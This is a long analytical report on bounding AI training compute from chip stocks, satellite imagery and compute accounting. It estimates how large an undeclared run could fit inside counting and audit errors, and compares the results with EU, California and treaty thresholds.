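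Not knowing a run's numerical precision is a serious problem for estimates that start from hardware. Suppose an analyst knew that a run used 25,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total would be 7.7×10^25 FLOP at 16 bits or 1.5×10^26 at 8 bits. Those figures fall on opposite sides of 10^26, and the analyst could not tell which was right from a chip count or a satellite image.

Nesov's new numbers are also guesses. They fit Anthropic's statement, but that statement sets only one upper limit, and several uncertain assumptions can be adjusted to satisfy it. For example, keeping 120 tokens per parameter and halving the model to 325 billion parameters would give 7.6×10^25 FLOP. That would require a serving utilisation of only about 30%, and Nesov instead made smaller changes to several assumptions.

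An error of a factor of four is well within the margin of about a factor of 31 that Epoch AI gives its speculative estimates. The direction of the errors is more troubling, because Kaplan's remark that public estimates have typically been too high suggests a shared bias. Independent errors would tend to cancel out across many models, but outsiders often rely on the same prices, the same hardware trends and one another's work, so averaging their estimates wouldn't remove the bias. Forecasts built on such estimates, including Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, could also be too high.

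### Why developers train below capacity

A large run is risky because it commits the developer to one set of methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they pay for a long pretraining run. Developers get that assurance from small experiments, which is one reason research takes so much of Anthropic's spending.

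Waiting can also reduce the compute needed to train an equally good model. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 cut it to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4 illustrates the risk of committing most of a fleet to one run. By Epoch AI's estimate it took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 could have done roughly 6.8×10^26 in 100 days, which makes the ratio only 1.4, although the compute figure is an outside estimate and may be too high for the reasons above. According to Transformer, evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers were using.

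Serving costs also give companies a reason not to train very large models. Suppose Anthropic had used its full 100-day bound at the end of 2025, 4.1×10^27 FLOP, to train one model with 60 training tokens per active parameter. The model would have had about 3.4 trillion active parameters, and generating each token would have taken 7.5 times as much arithmetic as with Nesov's 450-billion-parameter model. Training would have required about 200 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. With the same compute, a company could train a model with fewer active parameters, but it would have to find or generate even more text.

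Developers can also improve a model considerably without a larger pretraining run. In the data 机器之心 reports, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning probably explains both differences. It lets a company keep reusing a modest base model, though it also counts towards a run's compute and so doesn't by itself make the totals small.

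Safety concerns may also lead a company to train less than it could. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and redirect the effort to security and alignment. The chips remain available during such a delay, so the bound stays the same.

### Can the ratio turn a bound into an estimate?

The ratio of the bound to training compute varies too much across the cases above for an analyst to estimate a company's largest run by dividing its bound by a fixed number such as 20. The ratio was roughly 1.4 for Grok 4, between 4 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 25 for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and more than 41 for any Claude model below 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic trained on its end-of-2025 fleet. Dividing by 20 would have put Grok 4 at 3.4×10^25 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate.

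The sample isn't representative either. Developers choose which figures to publish, and most of these runs produced models that the company released. The most important ratio would be for a company's largest run, which may be a failed experiment or an internal model.

Even one company's past ratios are a poor guide to its future ones. At prices of $2.60 to $2 an hour, Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion covers an average of 1.7 to 2.2 million H100e, which could do 6×10^27 to 8×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. If so, the ratio would already be 60 to 80 and would keep rising as the fleet grew. Nesov, however, guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which would lower the ratio to about 4 or 5.

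An analyst with no other information could reasonably guess that a commercial developer's largest released model used between 2% and 25% of the developer's 100-day bound, but should expect exceptions like Grok 4. Company records would be far more useful. If the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit published the compute of its largest run each quarter, including runs for unreleased models, outsiders could track the ratio of actual compute to the bound directly.

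Past ratios are not a reliable guide if an actor, such as a government in a hurry, sets commercial reasons aside and tries to do the largest training run it can. The ratio for that run could be close to 1, or below 1 if the run lasted longer than 100 days.

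## How large a run could fit inside the errors of the count?

An analyst can rule out a large undeclared run only by accounting for all of an actor's chips. Some chips may be at sites that nobody has found, and others are in known data centres where outsiders can't tell what the chips were used for. Either group could be large enough for a frontier run.

At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, every 32,500 H100e missing from the count leave room for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

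### Chips with no known owner

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how many chips could be missing, using Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to named companies. Chinese buyers, which the dataset treats as a single group, had another 1.12 million. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

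The figures are labeled "chips" but are H100-equivalents (H100e). The total matches the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the 1.12 million is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that China holds just over 5%. The unit matters to anyone searching for the hardware, because a million H100e could be about 395,000 Blackwell chips or 7 million of the much slower H20s.

A million H100e could perform about 3.1×10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run, roughly six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. All 4.5 million untraced H100e could perform 1.4×10^28 FLOP in the same time.

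Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million is a judgement, for which they give no calculation. Much of the 3.36 million is probably not secret. Epoch AI lists the likely owners as smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, businesses that buy their own hardware, national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects supported by governments outside the United States. The sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. To find customers, a cloud company has to advertise its capacity, so a patient researcher could trace many of these chips. Others, including smuggled chips, will be harder to trace.

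However, the count of 15.7 million chips is less certain than the term "traced" implies, because nobody has matched individual chips to buildings. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates. The 90% range for Google's fleet alone spans 1.6 million H100e, more than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as missing.

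Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten use their million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but that works only if every hidden cluster belongs to an unknown owner. A company or government with well-documented purchases could still keep some of its chips at an undisclosed site. Epoch AI can currently place less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at particular sites, so many more chips lack a known location than lack a known owner.

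The gap may also have grown since the end of 2025. If the same 5% were missing from the 49 million H100e projected for the end of 2026, the gap would be about 2.4 million H100e.

### Why scattered chips are not one cluster

The 3.1×10^27 FLOP figure holds only if one actor controls all the missing chips and uses them together. If a hundred unrelated owners each had 10,000 H100e, the largest run any of them could do alone would be 3.1×10^25 FLOP, a hundredth as much. Most of them would also have bought their chips for another purpose, such as renting them out, and would have to give that up to do the run.

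An actor gathering a million H100e would need to buy or rent them from many sellers, install them, connect them and get different kinds of hardware to run the same software. At the average efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the chips would need just over a gigawatt of IT power. Only the largest data centres have that much, and satellite images would very likely reveal another data centre of that size.

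Methods like DiLoCo let distant clusters train one model, so scattered chips are still a concern when a single actor already controls them or a state can order their owners to pool them. The upper bound therefore depends on the largest number of missing chips that a single actor could plausibly control. A sales total can't supply that number, but evidence about who has been buying can narrow it down.

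### The smallest site that imagery can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

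The limit exists because cooling equipment distinguishes data centres from other buildings. At 10 MW a site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site, however, can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and there are far more sites to check at that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

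All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe the evidence on concealment as very uncertain.

How much a missed site matters depends on the size of the run an inspector wants to rule out. The table compares the run a site could do against the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The third column assumes that the chips reach their full rated 16-bit speed, and the last column gives the treaty's target date for registering clusters of each size.

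| Size of site (H100e) | Run in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1×10^26 FLOP | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.1×10^25 FLOP | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.1×10^24 FLOP | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3.1×10^23 FLOP | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4.9×10^22 FLOP | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest sites, the registration targets are close to the time an isolated cluster would need to reach the limit, but they don't account for clusters working together. Ten unregistered clusters of 1,000 H100e each could jointly reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days at full speed, well before the deadline on day 10.

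A higher limit makes small sites much less important. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100e would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days but take eight years to reach 10^27. Imagery would therefore find nearly every site that could exceed the higher limit on its own.

More compute fits below the imagery limit as chips become more efficient. At Colossus 2's 845 watts per H100e, 10 MW of IT power supports about 11,800 H100e. At the 437 watts projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would support about 22,900 H100e, and a site at the imagery limit could do a 90-day run of 7×10^25 FLOP.

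### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than data centres, for three reasons.

Small sites matter if an actor can combine them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to identify it reliably by its power use. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 H100s.

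Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work unrelated to AI. Under a rule covering every medium-sized data centre, inspectors would have to visit hundreds of buildings with no AI chips, some of which house classified government networks. The inspectors would only want to know whether a building had AI chips and what those chips were doing.

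Their last argument is that new chips are much easier to monitor at the factories than to find after they have been sold around the world. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Sampling works well once a register exists. Suppose an owner has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that none is missing is 0.99^300, or about 5%. They would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip after checking only 0.03% of the register.

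That test can't reveal chips that were never on the register, and millions shipped before the register existed. Searching satellite images for the buildings that house these older chips helps, because the images don't depend on the owner's records or cooperation. They are best at finding the large sites where most chips are.

Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both, and Scher and colleagues combine the two in their draft treaty. Sales records give the total number of chips for each country, declarations and inspections show how many of those chips are at known sites, and inspectors still have to find the rest. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but only somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful at every size down to 16.

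Both methods would also become more effective over time. If every new chip were registered, the stock of untracked chips would stop growing, and inspectors could search for hidden sites without new ones appearing. The untracked chips would gradually wear out, but until then they could do as much arithmetic as before, even as their share of the world's stock shrank.

Of the tasks Koopmanschap and Barten examine, finding hidden capacity fails first as the limit on training runs falls. Monitoring a known chip is as feasible at a limit of 10^24 FLOP as at 10^27 FLOP, although a lower limit covers more actors and raises the cost.

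### Compute accounting

Compute accounting establishes what the chips have done, which even a complete count of them would not show. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the owner has to prove that none of its workloads contributed to such a run and that the workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

For a fleet of a million H100e over 90 days, the calculation would go like this:

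1. **Measure the capacity.** A million H100e running for 2,160 hours provide 2.16 billion chip-hours.
2. **List the uses.** The owner records every job, including which chips ran it and for how long.
3. **Check the list.** Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
4. **Work out how much capacity the verified jobs needed.** Inspectors also include any time when they can confirm that chips were switched off or idle. Suppose this comes to 2.03 billion chip-hours.
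5. **Subtract.** The remaining 130 million chip-hours are the most that an undeclared run could have used. They are equivalent to 60,000 chips running for the whole 90 days.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the same job can take very different amounts of chip time. Baker and colleagues give a formula for it:

**Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

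Suppose an owner declares a run of 3.1×10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would occupy 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At 50%, it would need only 80,000 over the same period, leaving the other 20,000 free for something else. A cautious inspector therefore assumes high utilisation and treats only 80,000 chips as accounted for by the run.

Caution of this kind can make an honest owner look guilty. Reflection's Beam run averaged about 14% of its chips' rated speed. An inspector who assumed 40% would account for only 35% of the chip time, and the other 65% would appear to be available for a secret run. Reflection could explain the difference with records of its restarts and repeated steps, but the inspector would then have to verify those records too. Baker and colleagues suggest offering owners technical help to reach the assumed utilisation, which would reduce the unexplained chip time but not eliminate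 it.

Inspectors could instead estimate the arithmetic that the chips performed, for example from their power use. They would not have to guess the utilisation, but their estimate would include repeated arithmetic that the owner's declaration may leave out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5×10^25. That is a pessimistic case, since repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third to the declared figure.

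On a large fleet, a discrepancy of that size would make the check almost useless. If inspectors measured 3.1×10^27 FLOP on a million H100e and accepted that a third of it might be repetition, about 10^27 FLOP could belong to an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much repetition an owner may use, but a strict limit would make training considerably less efficient. The problem mostly affects training, because chips serving users normally don't repeat arithmetic this way.

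Baker and colleagues also consider checking whether a chip's pattern of power use matches what the declared job should produce. All these methods need sensors that both sides trust, and the most precise versions might need one for every chip. A meter for each rack would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to work out how much of the rack's power went to the chips, which adds error.

Estimates of capacity and use from public information are too rough to subtract one from the other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates for China. Counting shipments, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity gave about 2.7 million H100e, while adding up the country's likely AI workloads gave about 2.8 million. The difference is minus 100,000 H100e, which is impossible for spare capacity. If each estimate could be wrong by 20%, the true remainder could be as much as a million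 H100e, enough for a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The near agreement supports the total, but we can't tell from it whether China had capacity to spare.

### A proposal with an error of about 6%

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed a form of compute accounting that AI companies could start using voluntarily. The aim is to slow AI development by moving chips from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Outsiders would need a way to check that the companies had moved the chips.

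Each company would log every job, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time and who started it. Staff and AI programs would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, capabilities research, other research and idle chips. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research. It would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

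Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research, even one that didn't mention compute, would depend on such disclosures. A company might promise, for example, to wait before using a new model internally, but nobody could confirm that it had kept the promise if some of its chips were unmonitored.

Dean and Larsen estimate that stricter auditing than in the basic version of their proposal could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to mislead the auditor. Companies have not yet adopted the system, so the error in practice could be considerably larger.

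If the 6% is a share of the whole fleet, a company with a million H100e could be using 60,000 of them for something other than what it reported. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of about 1.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is 18 times the EU threshold and more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A company could pass the audit after training an undeclared model with as much compute as some of the best released models.

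An audit with a 6% error would still be useful. Without it, the same company's 90-day bound would be 3.1×10^27 FLOP, so the audit would make the largest possible secret run about 17 times smaller. It would also be accurate enough for many questions about how a company divides its chips. But in their summary of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. The error is large compared with that limit, since a company that reported exactly 15% could really be using 21%.

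The 6% could take several forms, some much easier to detect than others. It might be thousands of small experiments in the wrong category, none of which produced a large model. It might instead be a single run using 60,000 chips for 90 days, or the entire fleet for about five and a half days. An auditor who checked each large cluster separately would have a good chance of noticing if the unexplained chip time was all in one cluster. A 90-day run would span about six fortnightly disclosures. If each audit had an independent 30% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. The audits might not be independent, though, because an auditor who misclassified the run once might well do so every time.

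The auditor needs to check idle chips as carefully as busy ones. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure lists 7% of a company's compute as idle, which on this fleet is 70,000 H100e. If the auditor accepted that figure without checking it, a run of more than 2×10^26 FLOP could fit in the idle category alone.

All these figures assume 90 days at 40% utilisation. Over a full year at 75%, 60,000 H100e could perform 1.4×10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times as much.

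### The same percentage hides more each year

As fleets grow, the same percentage error can hide a larger run. Baker and colleagues therefore think measurements from outside the chips are best suited to the early years of an agreement, before the amount of computing becomes too large. Better training methods add to the problem, because a hidden run of the same size produces a more capable model each year.

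OpenAI's fleet shows how fast this can happen. The table applies a 6% error to Epoch AI's year-end estimates of the fleet. The last column gives the largest error at which the count could still rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| End of year | OpenAI's fleet (H100e) | 6% of the fleet | Run within a 6% error | Error needed to rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
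| 2023 | 103,000 | 6,200 | 1.9×10^25 FLOP | 32% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 23,200 | 7.1×10^25 FLOP | 8.4% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 102,000 | 3.1×10^26 FLOP | 1.9% |

In 2023, even a very rough audit of OpenAI's fleet could have ruled out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP. By the end of 2025, an audit could have done so only if it left less than 2% of the fleet's chip time unexplained. If the fleet more than triples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, that limit will fall below 0.6%. Ordinary repairs keep chips idle for a larger share of the time than that, so auditors would have to verify downtime as carefully as work.

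Errors in finding chips and errors in checking their use can also add up. An actor with 60,000 unexplained H100e in its declared fleet and another 10,000 at an undiscovered site could do a 90-day run of 2.2×10^26 FLOP, if it could link them. Baker and colleagues suggest making each check stricter than the overall limit, for example by halving the amount each one may miss. To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would then have to rule out 5×10^25 FLOP in the declared fleet and another 5×10^25 at hidden sites. For a declared fleet of a million H100e, that means explaining all but 1.6% of its chip time over 90 days.

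## What decisions can a loose bound support?

A capacity bound settles whether training compute could exceed a threshold if the bound falls below that threshold, but adds little if it lies far above it. Officials concerned with different thresholds can therefore find the same bound decisive or nearly useless.

### When a bound changes the answer

Suppose an analyst assigns rough probabilities to the possible sizes of a company's largest training run, then learns the company's capacity bound. The analyst removes the sizes that the bound rules out and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

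| Size of the largest run | Before the bound | With a bound of 10^27 | With a bound of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 40% | 44% | 0% |
| Above 10^27 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An upper bound of 10^27 FLOP on the company's training compute is enough to show that it did not break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same bound only lowers the probability of a violation from 50% to 44%.

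The zeros are correct only if the inventory is complete. If there is a 10% chance that the analyst missed a large site, and the original beliefs apply in that case, even a bound of 10^26 leaves a 5% chance that the company exceeded it.

A chip count is also evidence of model size, because companies with more chips tend to train larger models. A bound of 10^28 FLOP rules out almost nothing in the table, but the earlier rule of thumb of 2% to 25% of the bound would put the company's largest released model between 2×10^26 and 2.5×10^27 FLOP. An analyst who expected a smaller model should raise their estimate.

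### The chips and power behind a threshold

Running the core formula backwards gives the hardware that a run of a given size needs:

**Number of chips = size of run ÷ (rated speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of running)**

One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table uses that figure, a rental price of $2 per H100e-hour, and the IT power per H100e at three existing sites.

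| Run | H100e needed | Power at Colossus 2's efficiency | At Colossus 1's | At Horinger's | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.3 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.7 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 2.7 MW | 4 MW | 7 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 27 MW | 40 MW | 68 MW | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 275 MW | 400 MW | 680 MW | $1.4 billion |

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 40 to 70 MW on older Nvidia chips or Huawei's, and less on the newest chips. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 MW, so a typical listed site is more than large enough. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres of about 10 MW or more. A typical listed site is well above that size, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needs a site below it.

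Given a full year, about 8,000 H100e drawing only 10 MW could also reach 10^26 FLOP.

The number of possible actors also rises steeply as the threshold falls. At the end of 2025, all five leading developers had enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days. Smaller or unknown owners outside China held 3.36 million H100e, which could make up at most about 100 stocks large enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, or about 1,000 large enough for a 10^25 FLOP run. The true numbers are lower because many of these owners have far fewer chips than such a run needs, and some have more.

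### Legal thresholds

The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities starting at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. According to IT之家, Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. That month it also published a policy framework that would let governments block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026)). By October, a bill that Anthropic had drafted with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

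For the largest developers, a capacity bound can't show which models cross California's or the EU's compute threshold. Anthropic's 100-day bound at the end of 2025 was 41 times California's threshold and 410 times the EU's. A regulator needs the company's own training records to identify those models.

The bound is much more useful for clearing small companies. Even at 75% of rated 16-bit speed for a year, a company would need about 430 H100e to reach 10^25 FLOP and 4,300 to reach 10^26. A regulator could exempt a company with fewer chips than the relevant number, counting rented ones, without asking what it had trained. The exemption would fail only if a run lasted longer than a year or built on a model someone else had trained.

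David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. The rental costs above partly support this objection. A well-funded startup can afford a $14 million run much more easily than a $140 million one, so the lower threshold would cover more companies.

Sacks also argued on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, though his 10^27 figure may be right for other developers.

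Sam McCandlish of Anthropic reads the same disclosure the opposite way and concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would miss some strong models. Even a threshold of 10^25 would miss some, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24.

### Comparing countries under export controls

Officials who control chip exports may want to keep a rival country's largest training run below some size. Refusing further sales can no longer keep China below 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size takes 325,000 H100e for 90 days and China had between 1.5 and 2.8 million at the end of 2025.

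Further sales do affect how many large runs a country could do at once. China's stock was enough for four to eight runs of 10^27 FLOP, and the American stock of about 14 million H100e for more than 40. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, China could do almost two more runs at once. An official deciding whether to allow such a sale can use that difference even if nobody expects China to put its whole stock into one run.

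The ratio of two bounds is also more reliable than either bound alone, because some errors cancel. The United States had 5 to 10 times as much AI computing capacity as China, and that ratio is the same whether both countries train for 90 days or a year. Errors that affect only one country do not cancel. If Chinese chips achieved half the utilisation of American ones, for example, the ratio of useful computing would be twice as large.

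The ratio of national chip stocks is a poor guide to the compute used for the models that companies release, though. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an online discussion, put the pretraining of two mid-2025 Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, at about 3×10^24 FLOP each. That was 100 to 200 times less than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a far wider gap than the one between American and Chinese chip stocks.

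This is partly because no Chinese company controlled the whole national stock. DeepSeek's stock in early 2025 was about a sixteenth of OpenAI's. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually large model. An official who wants to predict next year's commercial models should compare companies, and use the national bound only when considering a possible state project.

### Treaty limits on cluster size

Treaty drafters can set the bound themselves by limiting how much computing power a site may have, which can make a forbidden training run too slow to be practical.

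Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, both prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP but set different limits on speed. The table compares them with the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Proposal | Limit on a run | Limit on speed | Equivalent in H100s | Time to break the run limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
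| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100e, if unmonitored | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 116 days |

The H100 figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would prevent most runs above the run limit, because a legal cluster would need three years to reach it and few actors would wait that long. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a legal cluster could exceed the run limit in under four months at full speed, or nine and a half months at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would still have to check what each large cluster was doing.

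Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s could exceed that in 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40% of that speed, so their cap on unmonitored chips is too loose to enforce this limit.

Existing sites would break most of these speed limits. Colossus 2 is rated at about 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s, 15 times the limit in *Keep the Future Human*. Horinger, at 8×10^19, is within that limit but runs at eight times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. A cap on each site also works only if owners can't link their sites, and methods like DiLoCo make that hard to guarantee.

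### A compute bound is not a capability bound

Regulators and treaty drafters care about compute mainly because it indicates what a model can do. But developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the same capability takes less compute each year. These improvements also let a developer train a better model with a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

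Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and then fitted a simple relationship:

**Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

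The estimate is very uncertain because *k* comes from only 12 models. Across the three Llama generations, the results range from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. Using the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, gives about a ninefold fall each year.

Other estimates are lower. In May 2025 Redwood Research put overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

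The table shows how quickly a fixed limit would lose its meaning at each rate.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute each year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Redwood Research | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50-fold | 7 months |

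If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a 90-day training run that needs 32,500 H100e today would need about 5,400 after one year and 900 after two. At Colossus 1's efficiency, the power needed would fall from 40 MW to 6.7 MW and then 1.1 MW. Inspectors who could find every suitable site at the start would probably miss some within a year.

The actor's stock is also growing. If each year the stock grows 2.5-fold and methods improve sixfold, an actor with a tenth of the compute needed for some dangerous capability could reach it in about ten months.

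Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could explain part of this, so it doesn't imply that methods are improving seven times faster, but it is a reason not to treat sixfold as a ceiling.

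### Does having more compute still matter?

Better methods also help actors with large chip stocks. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability score, regardless of the methods used. The score of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, so a tenfold compute advantage equaled about eight months of progress.

If the United States and China used equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into one training run, an American chip stock 5 to 10 times as large as China's would put the American model roughly six to eight months ahead. That is a real advantage, but a modest one for an export policy that aims to keep a rival far behind.

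Another reply is that many improvements help only at large scale, so actors with few chips can't benefit much from them. The main evidence concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the switch made training about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same pattern.

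This helps someone enforcing a low limit, because methods would improve more slowly for small runs, but it hurts someone enforcing a high limit, because the required compute would fall faster in the range where frontier developers work. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this. The transformer experiments used about a billionth of the compute of a 10^26 run, so they can't show whether progress at 10^26 is much faster than at 10^24.

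Developers also need chips to find algorithmic improvements. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms but still considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

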